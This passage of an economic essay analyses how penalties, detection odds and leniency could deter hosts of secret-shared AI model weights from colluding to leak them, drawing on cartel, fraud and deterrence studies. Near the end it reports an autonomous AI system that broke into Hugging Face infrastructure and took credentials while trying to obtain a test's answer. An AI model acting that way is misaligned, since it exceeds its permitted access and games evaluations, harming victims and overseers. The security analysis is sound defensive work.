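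Selling the share may still raise the chance of discovery, but this added risk deters a host with an earlier breach less than one with a clean record. For example, if a host worth $17.5 billion has a 6 percent chance of losing everything for a leak, its average loss is $1.05 billion, just enough to deter it from a gain of $1 billion. If the host has already committed a small breach with a 10 percent chance of discovery and the same penalty, and the two chances are independent, leaking as well raises its chance of losing everything from 10 to 15.4 percent. That increase of 5.4 percentage points costs the host $945 million on average, which is less than the $1 billion gain, so the leak now pays. If a single audit would uncover both breaches, leaking might add almost nothing to the risk.

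The developer can restore the incentive to avoid worse breaches by lowering the penalties for small ones. Polinsky and Shavell point out that lower penalties for lesser offences will lead more people to commit them. They also suggest increasing the chance of punishment for the worse offence. For example, police could put more effort into finding kidnappers who kill their victims than into finding those who don't. A developer could likewise spend most of its investigative budget on suspected leaks, and less on late reports or missing logs. This works only where it can investigate leaks separately from these lesser breaches.

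### What mistakes cost honest hosts

If an innocent host faces a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion penalty, it will raise its price by at least $100 million, if it accepts the work at all. Five such hosts would add at least $500 million. A risk-averse company would ask for more. With the logarithmic utility used earlier, a company worth $3.72 trillion would want about $116 million.

Polinsky and Shavell note that honest people often far outnumber offenders, so sparing risk-averse people this danger can justify a much lower fine. Stigler includes innocent defendants' legal costs in the cost of enforcement. A false accusation therefore costs money even when the judge rejects it, and a company facing a trillion-dollar claim would spend heavily on its defence. Courts may also refuse to enforce a contractual penalty that is far above the developer's loss.

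The cost of mistakes falls mainly on the hosts that the developer should most want. A company worth $17.5 billion can't lose $1 trillion. Its average loss from the same 1 in 10,000 chance is at most $1.75 million, so it can bid about $98 million less than Microsoft could. A developer that chose hosts by price would therefore get the ones its penalty deters least.

### Making every host pay

A developer that can't tell which hosts leaked could impose collective liability, requiring all hosts to pay whenever a copy appears. In the running example, this would raise p to 5 percent and cut the break-even penalty to $20 billion.

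If any three of five hosts can rebuild the model and three of them leak it, the rule also penalizes the two innocent hosts. As the earlier calculation showed, the rule then deters a host only if its refusal might stop the leak.

Requiring all n shares puts every host in that position, but the copy may still have come from the developer. Suppose that, before any copy appears, the developer judges a leak from its own staff or computers to be nine times as likely as a leak from the hosts. The two sources would produce identical files, so a copy is equally likely to look as it does in either case, and the likelihood ratio is 1. Bayes' rule then gives

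posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio = 9 × 1 = 9.

The odds are still 9 to 1 that the copy came from the developer, so penalizing the hosts would be wrong nine times out of ten. To show that the hosts are more likely than not to be guilty, the developer would need evidence that is more than nine times as likely if they leaked the weights as if they didn't. For 95 percent confidence, the evidence would have to be 171 times as likely.

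The 9 to 1 odds are assumed, but they are plausible because a leak from the hosts needs all of them to cooperate, while a leak from the developer may need only one person with access. If there were a 0.9 percent chance that a copy stolen from the developer would surface during the contract, a $20 billion penalty would cost each host $180 million on average.

Collective liability would also give the developer less reason to protect its own copy, because the hosts would pay it when its security failed. Sending the penalties to a third party would remove that profit, but the hosts would still pay for the developer's lapses.

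### Employees and prison

The analysis so far assumes that the company decides whether to leak its share. But an administrator who can copy the share may sell it and keep the money, leaving the employer with a possible penalty. Buying from administrators may also be much cheaper. Paying $10 million to one administrator at each of three hosts would cost $30 million, compared with the $3 billion offered to the companies.

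Fines can do little to deter such a person. If the administrator owns $2 million, g/W is 5, so p would have to be 500 percent, and even certain punishment would not be enough if the administrator kept the bribe. If a court could also recover the bribe, the lowest p that would deter the leak would fall to 10/12, or 83 percent.

A penalty on the company gives it a reason to supervise its staff, for example by requiring two people to approve any copying of a share. But Polinsky and Shavell observe that an employer can punish staff only financially, through lower pay or dismissal, so it may be unable to stop them from rigging bids, for example, even if it wants to. They argue that prison for employees can therefore be worthwhile even when the employer could pay the whole fine. They also cite Jennifer Arlen's argument that companies may avoid monitoring their staff if discovering and reporting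 an offence would make the company liable.

A prison sentence is limited by the length of a person's life rather than by their wealth. To deter the administrator from taking $10 million when p is 0.5 percent, the sentence would have to be as unwelcome as losing $2 billion. At 5 percent, the equivalent loss falls to $200 million, and a long sentence might be that unwelcome for many people. Doubling a sentence may not double its effect because, as Polinsky and Shavell explain, much of the stigma comes with the first years and people give less weight to distant years. If so, improving detection is more useful than lengthening the sentence.

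Prison may work better against managers who would leak on the company's behalf. A manager who owns 1 percent of the company receives only $10 million of a $1 billion gain but serves the whole sentence. But the developer can't impose that sentence itself. It needs a law that covers the leak, a prosecutor willing to bring the case and a court that can reach the accused. Criminal courts usually require stronger proof than civil ones, so the chance of prison may be lower than the chance of a fine.

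### Other reasons not to leak

A penalty does not have to deter a host by itself. Customers can leave a host they merely suspect, without waiting for a court. In the running example the chance that the developer notices a leak and traces it to the right hosts is 0.2 × 0.1, or 2 percent, four times the chance that they pay. Suppose a host worth $17.5 billion loses everything when it has to pay, and loses half its value when customers suspect it but the developer can't prove its case or collect. Its average loss from leaking is then

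0.5% × $17.5 billion + 1.5% × $8.75 billion = about $219 million.

That is two and a half times what the penalty achieves alone, but much less than the $1 billion gain. Reputation raises the chance that the host suffers a loss, but the loss still comes out of the same $17.5 billion.

Security reduces the host's expected gain from leaking the weights. If the host's equipment and internal controls stop nine attempts in ten, and the buyer pays only for a working copy, the expected gain falls to $100 million. The $219 million is then enough to deter the host, provided that failed attempts are as likely to arouse suspicion as successful ones.

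The least certain figure here is the loss of half the company's value. Claims Journal reports that Fireworks was discussing a higher valuation in November despite disclosing two security breaches in the preceding weeks. But Fireworks was the victim in both cases, and customers might treat a host that sold their supplier's model much more harshly. If customers did not react at all, the average loss would fall back to $87.5 million, and leaking would still be slightly profitable.

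## How often hidden offences and leaked models have been traced

No fine can deter a host the size of Fireworks from a $1 billion gain unless p is above 5.7 percent. No host is known to have secretly pooled shares, so p can't be calculated from past cases. But economists have estimated how often companies are caught for other hidden offences, and the weights of a few unsplit models have leaked.

### Cartels

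A cartel is a group of competing companies that secretly agree to fix prices or divide up customers. Like colluding hosts, its members all profit and have reason to keep quiet. Authorities know how many cartels they have caught but not how many exist, so they can't calculate the detection rate directly.

Bryant and Eckard (1991), in *Price Fixing*, estimated the yearly chance of indictment from how long caught cartels had lasted. Their model assumes that cartels form at a steady average rate and that each has the same chance of ending in a given year, whatever its age. The rate at which cartels end is then one divided by their average duration. For example, an average of five years gives a rate of 0.2 a year, so the chance of ending within any one year is 1 − e^(−0.2), or about 18 percent. From American price-fixing cases, they concluded that the chance of indictment in a given year was at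 most 13 to 17 percent. Combe, Monnier and Legal (2008), in *Cartels*, applied the method to European Commission convictions since 1969 and found 12.9 to 13.3 percent.

Harrington and Wei, in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us*, explain why these figures are only upper limits. Cartels also collapse without being caught, for instance when members undercut one another. Suppose 1,000 cartels form every year, and 15 percent of those still running end each year. Of each year's 1,000, about 150 will last one year, 128 two years and 108 three years. If the authority finds a tenth of them, it will see about 15, 13 and 11. The proportions are the same either way, so durations show how quickly cartels end but not how many end because the authority intervened.

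Detection could therefore account for all of the 15 percent or almost none of it. If the yearly chance of detection is the full 15 percent, every cartel is eventually caught. If it is 3 percent, about 80 percent of cartels are never caught, and if it is 1 percent, about 93 percent are never caught. These figures assume that a newly collapsed cartel is as easy to catch as an active one. Harrington and Wei list several studies that used 15 percent as the chance of being caught, including one of Harrington's own.

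The method can also make policing look effective when cartels are just short-lived. Galano and García Oré (2026), in *Probability of Cartel Detection*, applied it to 44 Peruvian cartels that lasted 3.5 years on average and estimated a yearly detection rate of 25 percent, with a range of 18 to 31 percent. When they split the cases by period, the estimate was 61.3 percent under an older law that allowed criminal prosecution and 17.3 percent under the law that replaced it. Galano and García Oré do not treat this difference as evidence of better enforcement, because the cartels punished under the older law were much shorter-lived and the method gives a higher rate whenever durations are shorter.

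Peru's competition authority sets fines by Becker's rule, dividing the gain from the offence by a probability of detection that it chooses for each case. In the cases with available data, that probability averaged about 54 percent, which gives a fine of about 1.9 times the gain. At 25 percent, the fine would be four times the gain. Galano and García Oré caution that some cartels are easier to find than others, so we can't tell from one average whether each fine was too low.

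A different method comes from ecology, where a biologist estimating the number of fish in a lake might catch and mark 100, release them, and later catch 80. If 20 of the 80 have marks, about a quarter of all the fish are marked, so the lake holds about 400. Ormosi (2011), in *A tip of the iceberg?*, applied this method to companies, counting a first discovery by the European Commission as the mark and a later one as the recapture. His data covered 110 cases from 1984 to 2005, involving 492 companies, 94 of them repeat offenders.

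Companies can stop colluding between one year and the next, so Ormosi used a version of the method that allows for departures. If the Commission caught a company in the first and third of four years, the company must still have been catchable in the second, so that year counts as a miss. In the fourth year it may have escaped detection again or stopped colluding. Ormosi looked for the yearly detection and departure rates that made all 492 histories most probable. The estimated detection rate was below 20 percent in all but three years and often below 10 percent.

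This too is an upper limit, because it describes only companies that the Commission caught at least once, and those it never caught were presumably no easier to find. The method also works only when there are enough repeat offenders, and none are known among hosts of secret-shared weights.

### From a yearly rate to a total

A cartel risks detection in each year it runs. If the chance of detection is a constant q a year, the chance of detection within n years is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

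| Yearly chance | Within 2 years | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| 5% | 10% | 23% | 40% |
| 13% | 24% | 50% | 75% |
| 17% | 31% | 61% | 84% |

Cartel members have to keep meeting, setting prices and checking that nobody cheats, whereas hosts can copy their shares in a day and never contact one another again. After that, the main risk of detection comes from the buyer, who may reveal the leak while using the model. The buyer might use the copy for only about two years before better models replace it. Even if leaks were caught at the same rate as cartels, 13 percent a year, the chance of catching one within two years would be 24 percent.

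That 24 percent already covers three of the four steps to a penalty, all but collecting it. Bryant and Eckard counted cases that the government brought, and Combe and colleagues counted convictions, so in every case counted the authority had noticed the cartel, identified its members and gathered evidence against them.

### Corporate fraud after the fall of Arthur Andersen

Arthur Andersen, one of the world's largest accounting firms, collapsed in 2002 over its audits of the energy company Enron. Its clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reasons to examine the old accounts closely. Regulators, investors and journalists were also paying attention to these companies. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, used this extra scrutiny to estimate how much fraud normally stays hidden.

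Suppose Andersen's former clients commit fraud at the same rate, F, as other companies. Let d be the normal chance that a fraud is detected, and D the chance under the extra scrutiny the former clients received. The fraction of companies caught is then dF among the others and DF among the former clients, and the ratio of the two is d/D, whatever F is. According to the University of Toronto's *Two out of three corporate frauds go undetected, research finds*, the former clients had three times as much detected fraud, so d is a third of D. Since D can't exceed 100 percent, d is at most about 33 percent.

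Dyck and colleagues infer from this that about 10 percent of large listed American companies are committing securities fraud in any year, three times the share that is detected. The detection rate depends on what counts as fraud. It was 29 percent for securities fraud found by auditors and 52 percent for cases in which the American securities regulator took action over a company's accounts.

The calculation fails if Andersen's clients were already more dishonest than other companies, because some of the extra fraud would then reflect worse behaviour and the normal detection rate would be higher than one in three. Dyck and colleagues checked for differences such as industry and region and found that their estimates held up, though no check can rule out every difference.

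*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examined all reported frauds in large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Investors, auditors and the securities regulator played a smaller part in exposing them than one might expect. Employees, journalists and industry regulators exposed much of the fraud, and people were more likely to come forward if they had inside information or stood to receive money. Few people would have inside information about a leak by hosts, and a journalist or industry regulator would have nothing to examine unless someone at a host or at the buyer talked.

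### The American amnesty of 1993

In 1993, the US Justice Department gave cartel members a stronger reason to confess by making immunity almost automatic for the first company to do so. Before then, the department had wide discretion to refuse immunity, and only about one company a year applied.

A rise in the number of cartels caught after such a change could mean better detection or more cartels. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, separated these explanations by tracking discoveries over time. In his model, companies in an industry may start colluding, stop on their own or get caught. If the amnesty improves detection, discoveries should jump at once, because the authority catches more of the cartels that already exist. If it also deters new cartels, discoveries should later fall below their original level, because there are fewer cartels to find.

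Miller tested these predictions on every indictment and similar charge over 20 years, and the results were consistent with improvements in both detection and deterrence. They don't show how likely detection was before or after the change. A later fall in discoveries could also mean the surviving cartels had learned to hide better.

European evidence is less clear. Ormosi's estimated detection rate peaked in 1993 and again in 1998. He suggests the American amnesty may explain the first peak, and Europe's own 1996 programme and a specialised cartel unit set up in 1998 may explain the second. A further European reform in 2002 had no visible effect.

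Galano and García Oré report that Peru began exempting cartel informants from fines in 1996, but no cartel member applied while that law was in force. They suggest that the exemption left applicants open to criminal prosecution. Peru ended criminal penalties for cartels in 2008. The first application arrived in 2012, and companies had filed 27 by 2022. A host deciding whether to confess would face the same problem if the developer waived its penalty but a prosecutor could still bring charges.

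### Intruders and an insider at Google

Computer intrusions are usually discovered much faster than cartels. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, reported in *M-Trends 2025* that victims took a median of 11 days to find out about the intrusions it investigated in 2024. In 57 percent of cases, the victim learned of the intrusion from someone else, such as the police, a security company or the attackers. The median excludes intrusions that nobody has noticed.

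A host that leaks its own share has permission to read the file, so security software that looks for intruders has nothing to flag. The case of Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, is a closer comparison than a break-in. According to the US indictment, Ding began copying confidential files about Google's AI chips and data centres in May 2022 and continued for about a year, taking more than 500. He pasted the contents into a notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account.

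Google first noticed an upload in December 2023, when Ding was sending more files to a second account. He told an investigator that he wanted the files as evidence of his work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted them. Later that month Google learned that he had spoken at an investor conference in Beijing as head of a Chinese start-up. It then searched his network activity records and found the earlier uploads, which had begun about 19 months before. Prosecutors charged him in March 2024, and a jury convicted him in January 2026, more than three and a half years after he began copying files.

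Ding took documents, not weights, and he acted against his employer. Google could trace him because it kept the records of his activity and could search them once it became suspicious. With secret-shared weights, the host keeps the records of who read its share, and a host that intends to leak can stop keeping them or alter them. The developer would need records that the host can't change. Ding's appearance in Beijing also gave Google a reason to look, and a careful buyer would avoid raising the developer's suspicion.

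### Weights that escaped

Meta released its LLaMA language models to approved researchers in late February 2023. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan, and copies spread online. Meta had given the same files to many people, so nobody could tell from the weights who had posted them. Meta never publicly named a source, and no one is known to have been penalized.

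At the end of January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Other users noticed that its answers closely resembled those of models from Mistral, a French developer. Within about three days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked a compressed version of an older Mistral model. He said the copy carried a watermark but did not say whether the watermark had led Mistral to the customer. He named neither the employee nor the company, and Mistral announced no penalty.

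A mark like Miqu's helps trace a leak when each customer receives a different copy. In a secret-shared model, the mark would be the same whichever hosts pooled their shares, so it could show only that the copy came from the hosts' version.

The two breaches at Fireworks AI in October 2026 became known without anyone posting a model. In the first, intruders used an employee's credentials to enter the company's internal systems. Fireworks disclosed the intrusion in early October, and Cybernews' *Uber confirms data breach exposing thousands of drivers’ personal information* says that Uber, an affected customer, heard about it on 9 October. Claims Journal reports that Fireworks confirmed a month later that the intruders had also reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" belonging to a limited number of accounts. Fireworks said that evidence linked a criminal group to the breach, but the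 report does not name the group.

The second breach began at an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. According to the Russian business magazine *Инк* (Inc.), intruders used their access to the provider to enter Fireworks' development systems on 24 October, and the company noticed suspicious activity the same day. *Инк* lists model weights among the data affected. Fireworks notified the police but did not say who was responsible. Claims Journal mentions no arrest or fine in either case.

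Noticing the intruders took much less time than working out what they had taken. UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack* reports that Fireworks alerted the software company Notion on 2 November, when Fireworks believed that only artificial test data was involved. On 6 November, Fireworks warned that real customer records might have leaked, and on 8 November it confirmed the list.

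| Case | How it became known | Source named | Time taken | Known penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 2023 | Someone posted the weights | No | About a week from release to posting | None |
| Miqu, 2024 | Someone posted the weights | Only as a customer's employee | About three days from posting to confirmation | None |
| Fireworks, first breach, 2026 | Fireworks disclosed an intrusion | Only as a criminal group | About a month from disclosure to confirmation that models were affected | None |
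| Fireworks, second breach, 2026 | Fireworks noticed suspicious activity | No | Noticed the same day, with a public statement 16 days later | None |

If the models at Fireworks had been secret-shared, with fewer than t shares of each in its systems, the intruders would have gained nothing they could use. But a host that had sold its share could blame a breach like these, and the developer would have to show that the intruders had not taken the share.

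In one other intrusion in 2026, the party responsible was identified. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure and gained access to internal datasets and credentials. It reported no theft of weights. Within days, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The models had been trying to obtain the answer to an internal test. OpenAI had not set out to steal anything and had reason to help the victim understand the attack, whereas a host that sold its share would have strong reason to stay silent.

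### Leaks that would leave no record

In both the LLaMA and Miqu cases, someone posted the model publicly, so its developer was bound to find out. A buyer who pays for weights would usually want to keep them private, to avoid a lawsuit and to stop rivals from getting the model free. There is no publicly confirmed case of colluding parties selling a frontier model's weights to a private buyer. That could mean that no such sale has happened or that all such sales have gone unnoticed.

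We can't tell from the number of known leaks whether leaks are rare or rarely noticed. If four are known, the chance of noticing a leak is 100 percent if there were no others, but 1 percent if there were another 396. The cartel studies deal with this by using how long cartels lasted or how often firms reoffended, but too few leaks of weights are known for either method.

The absence of known penalties is also weak evidence that penalties are unlikely. Neither of the two public postings led to a publicly known penalty. But if the true chance of a penalty were 78 percent, both cases would still go unpunished about 5 percent of the time, so even a chance that high is hard to rule out. Mistral may also have reached a private settlement with its customer.

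The list of known leaks might also be short because fear of being caught has stopped some people from leaking weights, a decision that leaves no record. For cartels, Davies and Ormosi estimate that deterrence prevents at least twice as much harm as detection removes, and that the harm authorities detect is at most a sixth of the total potential harm.

A developer could adapt the Andersen comparison to measure detection among hosts by choosing some at random, investigating them far more thoroughly than the rest, and comparing the number of leaks found in each group. Andersen's new auditors had years of accounts to reopen, and a cartel's customers can compare its prices with prices elsewhere, but if a host kept no record of copying its share, even the thorough investigation might find nothing. The developer would then learn only that it had found no leaks in either group. The comparison would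 also need many hosts, and the arrangement in the running example has five.

### Values of p that fit the records

About a third of corporate frauds come to light, and a cartel faces at most a 24 percent chance of detection over two years at the European rate. Both offences leave more evidence than copying a share does, so assuming a detection probability p above about 25 percent for a private sale would be optimistic unless the developer adds a means of detection that the authorities in these studies lacked.

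The records set no corresponding lower limit. They are consistent with both the 0.5 percent in the running example and 0.05 percent. For a $1 billion gain, the break-even penalty could therefore be from $4 billion to $2 trillion or more.

To deter a host the size of Fireworks, p, the chance that a leak ends in a penalty, must be at least 5.7 percent. That is about a quarter of the chance that a cartel is convicted over two years. Because a copied share leaves so little evidence, p seems unlikely to be that high without better tracing, though the records don't rule it out. For a host that could lose as much as Microsoft's shareholders' equity, the minimum is 0.24 percent, or about a hundredth of the cartel figure. It is much easier to believe that p reaches this level, but that is still a guess, because none of these studies or cases measures p for hosts that collude to rebuild a secret-shared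 model.

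## Experiments on the likelihood and the size of punishment

Under the formula g/p, the chance of a penalty and its size are interchangeable, so a 5 percent chance of losing $20 billion should deter a host as much as a 0.5 percent chance of losing $200 billion. If real decision-makers care more about the chance than the amount, a developer that can rarely catch anyone needs a larger penalty than the formula gives, and if they care more about the amount, it can use a smaller one. Experimenters can test which matters more because they set both the chance and the amount.

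### Learning about fines from experience

*Frequency of enforcement is more important than the severity of punishment* (Teodorescu, Plonsky and colleagues, 2021) reports four studies with 816 participants, drawn from students and an online panel. Participants could repeatedly earn more by reporting a false result. According to Technion Canada's *On Violations, Enforcement, and Deterrence*, nobody checked the answers in the first stage. In the second, the researchers warned that they would check answers at random and fine every false one they found. One group faced frequent checks and small fines, and another faced rare checks and large fines. Both policies cost a cheat the same amount on average.

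Frequent small fines reduced cheating more than rare large ones in every study. The difference was especially large among people who had cheated most before the checks began, and it persisted when the researchers announced the size of the fine but not how often they would check. The difference grew as checks became rarer and vanished when they were moderately common.

The proposed explanation is that people deciding whether to cheat recall only a few past occasions, which seldom include a rare event. Suppose cheating earns $1 each time and a person remembers five earlier attempts. A 10 percent chance of a $15 fine and a 1 percent chance of a $150 fine both cost $1.50 on average, so cheating doesn't pay under either policy. But the person will cheat if they remember no fines, and won't if they remember even one, because it outweighs the $5 earned on five attempts. They therefore cheat 59 percent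 of the time (0.9⁵) when fines are common and 95 percent of the time (0.99⁵) when fines are rare.

Psychologists call this tendency underweighting of rare events. In *Underweighting of rare events in social interactions*, Plonsky, Roth and Erev (2021) tested it in two experiments with 312 participants in total, using a repeated game about risk-taking in a pandemic. In the basic version of the game, people clearly preferred the dangerous option.

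People who read the odds, instead of learning them by trial, tend to give rare outcomes more weight than their probability warrants. Prospect theory, a model of choice that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, describes this tendency. A host considering a leak is closer to this case, because it decides once and its contract states the penalty. A penalty somewhat below g/p might therefore deter it.

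A host that goes years without an audit may conclude that nobody is checking. Hakimov and Kajackaite (2022), in *Breaking bad*, found something similar in a large online cheating game. Participants seldom cheated when they knew about the checks or when the experimenters promised not to check their reports. Those who did not know which rule applied began to cheat significantly more often after several rounds without a check. Regular audits of whatever the developer can observe might keep hosts from concluding that nobody is checking, though they would not reveal a share that a host had copied in secret.

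### When people know the odds

Friesen (2009) reached the opposite conclusion to Teodorescu and colleagues in *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment*, a working paper that appeared in a journal in 2012. The 139 participants, all students at the University of Queensland, first made ten choices between a safer and a riskier lottery, which measured their attitude to risk. They then decided 30 times whether to pay to comply with a regulation or to break it and risk a fine. The cost of complying, the chance of inspection and the fine varied between decisions. Friesen paid each student for one lottery and one compliance decision drawn at random, and they earned about 30 Australian dollars on average.

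In 16 of the decisions, students would save money on average by breaking the rule, because complying cost more than the average fine. Friesen compared decisions in which the average fine was the same but the chance of inspection differed. Raising the chance by one percentage point, with a correspondingly smaller fine, reduced the probability that a student complied by slightly less than one point. A larger fine therefore deterred students more than a higher chance of inspection did. Becker's theory predicts this for risk-averse people, and 83 percent of the students were risk-averse in the lottery task. Students who chose more of the safer lotteries were also more likely to comply.

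In another ten decisions, the expected fine exceeded the cost of complying, which is the situation a developer wants to create. Neither a higher chance of punishment nor a larger fine was consistently better at deterring offences. Of six direct comparisons, four showed no difference, one favoured the higher chance and one the larger fine. Friesen's main result therefore applies to offences that are still profitable on average. A leak by a host with too few assets is such an offence, but the developer cannot increase that host's penalty.

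The results may also depend on who participates. Friesen describes an earlier experiment by Michael Block and Vernon Gerety, who had students and prisoners play an antitrust game. Students responded more to larger fines, while prisoners responded more to a higher chance of detection. That would fit Becker's theory if prisoners enjoyed risk, but Block and Gerety measured risk attitudes and found no difference between the groups. Mahasuweerachai and SrungBoonmee (2021) review experiments on cheating and call the results mixed.

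A host would know the penalty but have to guess p, unlike Friesen's students, who knew the chance of inspection. Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026), in *Opening the Black Box*, studied that situation with 675 participants in groups of three. One member of each group could take about €9 intended for the German Red Cross. A second member had chosen the chance of detection, from 25 to 85 percent, but the first saw only the size of the penalty. Before deciding whether to take the money, the first member guessed the chance of detection for each of four possible penalties, with a bonus for a correct guess.

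When someone deliberately chose the penalty, enforcers tended to combine larger penalties with more detection. Takers did not expect this, and their average guess of the chance of detection hardly changed between the smallest penalty and one 19 times as large. A developer that raises its penalty therefore probably can't count on hosts to infer that it has also become better at tracing leaks. On this evidence, they also wouldn't take an enormous penalty as a sign that its tracing is poor. Each group played only once, as hosts would, but even the lowest chance of detection in the experiment was about the highest that is plausible for a private sale of weights, judging by the records of other hidden offences.

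Deterrence could also depend on what a developer tells its hosts. In *Deterrence Effects of Enforcement Schemes*, people lied less when they knew only part of the range of possible fines, in particular the minimum, than when they knew the whole range. A developer might similarly disclose only the minimum its tracing can do, though the experiment varied what people knew about fines, not detection.

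### Evidence from outside the laboratory

Most field research on deterrence concerns street crime. Friehe and colleagues cite a 2013 review by the criminologist Daniel Nagin for the argument that the certainty of being caught often deters more reliably than the severity of the punishment. NSI (2024) cites Nagin and a review by the economists Aaron Chalfin and Justin McCrary as evidence that people's estimates of the risk often, but not always, affect how much they break rules. The data are hard to interpret because changes in enforcement seldom happen at random. For example, a city may hire more police because crime is rising, which can make policing look useless or even harmful. Street crime also has victims and witnesses, so extra police have leads to follow.

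*Learning from Law Enforcement* (Dušek and Traxler, 2020) used speed-camera records covering more than a million cars. After drivers received a ticket, their rate of speeding fell by a third and repeat offences by 70 percent, while a higher fine added little. Much of this effect depends on having been caught. Developers could not use this effect to deter hosts, because the weights would already have leaked by the time a host was caught.

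Evidence on how companies respond to p and the penalty is limited and mixed. Hosts are companies, and their lawyers and finance departments might help them weigh the two more carefully than students or drivers do. *Regulation enforcement* examined mines between 2004 and 2009, when penalties for safety violations and the number of inspections rose at separate times. Mines did not improve safety when only the penalties rose, but accidents fell significantly once inspections also increased. Because penalties were already higher by then, we can't tell whether more inspections would have worked as well with the old penalties.

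Friesen reports a contrary result from Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward, who studied water pollution by industrial plants and found that past fines deterred violations more than inspections did. They measured fines by whether any firm had received one in the previous year. When one firm is fined, others learn both that the regulator catches polluters and how much it fines them, so the study does not isolate the effect of the penalty's size.

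According to *Building Better Compliance*, Dorothy Lund and Natasha Sarin's study of American corporate crime suggests that larger fines alone won't make companies comply, and that leaders and employees also have to take compliance more seriously. NYU's *How to Punish a Corporation* says that the probability of being caught and convicted matters far more than the size of fines. But it bases this partly on studies of prison sentences and the death penalty, which are weak evidence of how a cloud company's board would behave.

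A mine can count inspectors' visits, but a host can only guess p, even if it calculates perfectly. The stakes are also much larger than in a laboratory. *Experimental evidence of the effect of financial incentives and detection on dishonesty* describes earlier experiments that raised the reward for cheating, typically from a few cents to a few dollars, with no consistent effect. In one, cheating rose as the reward increased from $0.50 to $3, then fell as it increased further. People who give up a few dollars to feel honest might not give up $1 billion, and a company may have no single person who feels responsible for the decision.

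### A cartel experiment with no outside detection

In all these studies, the threat came from an outside enforcer, but hosts that collude also have to worry about one another. In Becker's model, a fine has no effect if the chance of paying it is zero. *Trust, Leniency and Deterrence* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2011; journal version 2015) tested whether this still holds when offenders can report their partners.

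In one experiment, 256 students at Tor Vergata University in Rome played in anonymous pairs, each running a firm. Each student earned 100 points a round if both charged the competitive price of 3, and 180 if both charged 9. A student who cut the price to 7 while the partner stayed at 9 earned 296 and left the partner with 20. After every round, a pair had an 85 percent chance of continuing together. If a pair split up, the students met new partners, unless they had already played 20 rounds. Students earned about €24 on average from the game, at 200 points to the euro.

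Two students formed a cartel if they both chose to discuss prices, which made them liable for a fine. The price they agreed on was not binding. Each could report the cartel secretly after setting a price, and had another chance to report it after seeing the partner's price. If neither reported it, the computer detected the cartel with a probability of 10, 2 or 0 percent, depending on the version of the game. Under ordinary fines, both students paid after a report, including the one who made it. Under leniency, a student who reported alone paid nothing and the partner paid the full fine. If both reported at the same time, each paid half.

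With a fine of 1,000 points, or €5, and no chance of outside detection, students tried to form a cartel on about 54 percent of occasions under ordinary fines and 28 percent under leniency. Bigoni and colleagues attribute the difference to the amount of trust a cartel needs. Let A be what a student gains by keeping to the agreement when the partner does too, and B what the student loses by keeping to it when the partner cheats. Keeping to the agreement pays only if the student thinks the partner will do so with a probability of at least

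B/(A + B).

With the payoffs above, each student in an honest pair can expect 180 points a round for an average of 6.7 rounds, or 1,200 points. Cutting the price once and competing from then on yields 863, so A is 337. If both students cut the price to 7, each earns 171, while a student who stays at 9 when the partner cuts earns 20, so B is 151. Keeping to the agreement is therefore worthwhile only if the partner is at least 31 percent likely to keep to it too. An ordinary fine does not change this figure, because it falls on honest and cheating members alike.

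Under leniency, a partner who cheats will also report. A student who kept to the agreement then ends the round with 20 − 1,000 points, while one who also cheated and reported has 171 − 500. B rises to 651 and the trust needed to 66 percent. The table applies this calculation to each version of the game. The percentages in the last column follow from the rates and differences that Bigoni and colleagues report.

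| Rule | Fine in points | Chance of outside detection | Trust needed | Attempts to form a cartel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine | 0 | 0 | 31% | about 78% |
| Ordinary fines | 200 | 10% | 31% | 59% |
| Ordinary fines | 1,000 | 2% | 31% | 38% |
| Ordinary fines | 1,000 | 0 | 31% | 54% |
| Leniency | 200 | 10% | 50% | 34% |
| Leniency | 1,000 | 2% | 75% | 25% |
| Leniency | 1,000 | 0 | 66% | 28% |

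Under ordinary fines, raising the chance of detection from zero to 2 percent cut attempts by 16 percentage points. Under leniency, the same change cut them by only 3 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. Raising the fine from 200 to 1,000 points had a larger effect under leniency, reducing attempts by 9 percentage points even though the chance of detection fell enough to keep the average fine the same.

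Students' behavior after forming a cartel supports the distrust explanation. In the leniency game without outside detection, all 20 students' price cuts came with a secret report. Under ordinary fines with no outside detection, only about one in 200 did.

Distrust does not explain all of the drop in attempts to form cartels. Under ordinary fines, the 1,000-point penalty reduced attempts from 78 to 54 percent even though no outsider could detect a cartel and reporting one was expensive. Bigoni and colleagues suggest that some students avoided cartels because the instructions called them illegal, while the instructions for the game without fines did not. That can't account for the further drop from 54 to 28 percent, because both of those groups read that cartels were illegal.

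The ability to report can also help a cartel. With a 200-point fine and no leniency, students sometimes reported a partner who had cut the price, to punish the partner even though they were fined too. When Bigoni and colleagues removed the option to report, attempts to form cartels fell from 59 to 32 percent. If a developer lets hosts report one another but still penalizes the host that reports, colluding hosts could use reports to discipline each other, at least if the penalty is small.

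Each version of the game was run in only one session, with 32 students. Students in a session met one another repeatedly, so one unusually suspicious or trusting group could have shifted a result. The statistical tests account for links between decisions by the same student or pair, but they can't replace further sessions.

### Whether distrust would deter hosts

Suppose three hosts the size of Fireworks each gain $1 billion from a leak that the developer can't discover by itself. A host that reports the others escapes the penalty, and the others lose everything they have, $17.5 billion each. Joining the leak then pays only if the chance that either partner reports it is below 5.7 percent. If the two partners decide independently, each must be at least 97 percent likely to stay silent. That requires a lot of trust between companies that may compete with one another. The risk of being reported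 also lasts as long as the developer can still collect the penalty, whereas in the experiment liability ended when a pair split up.

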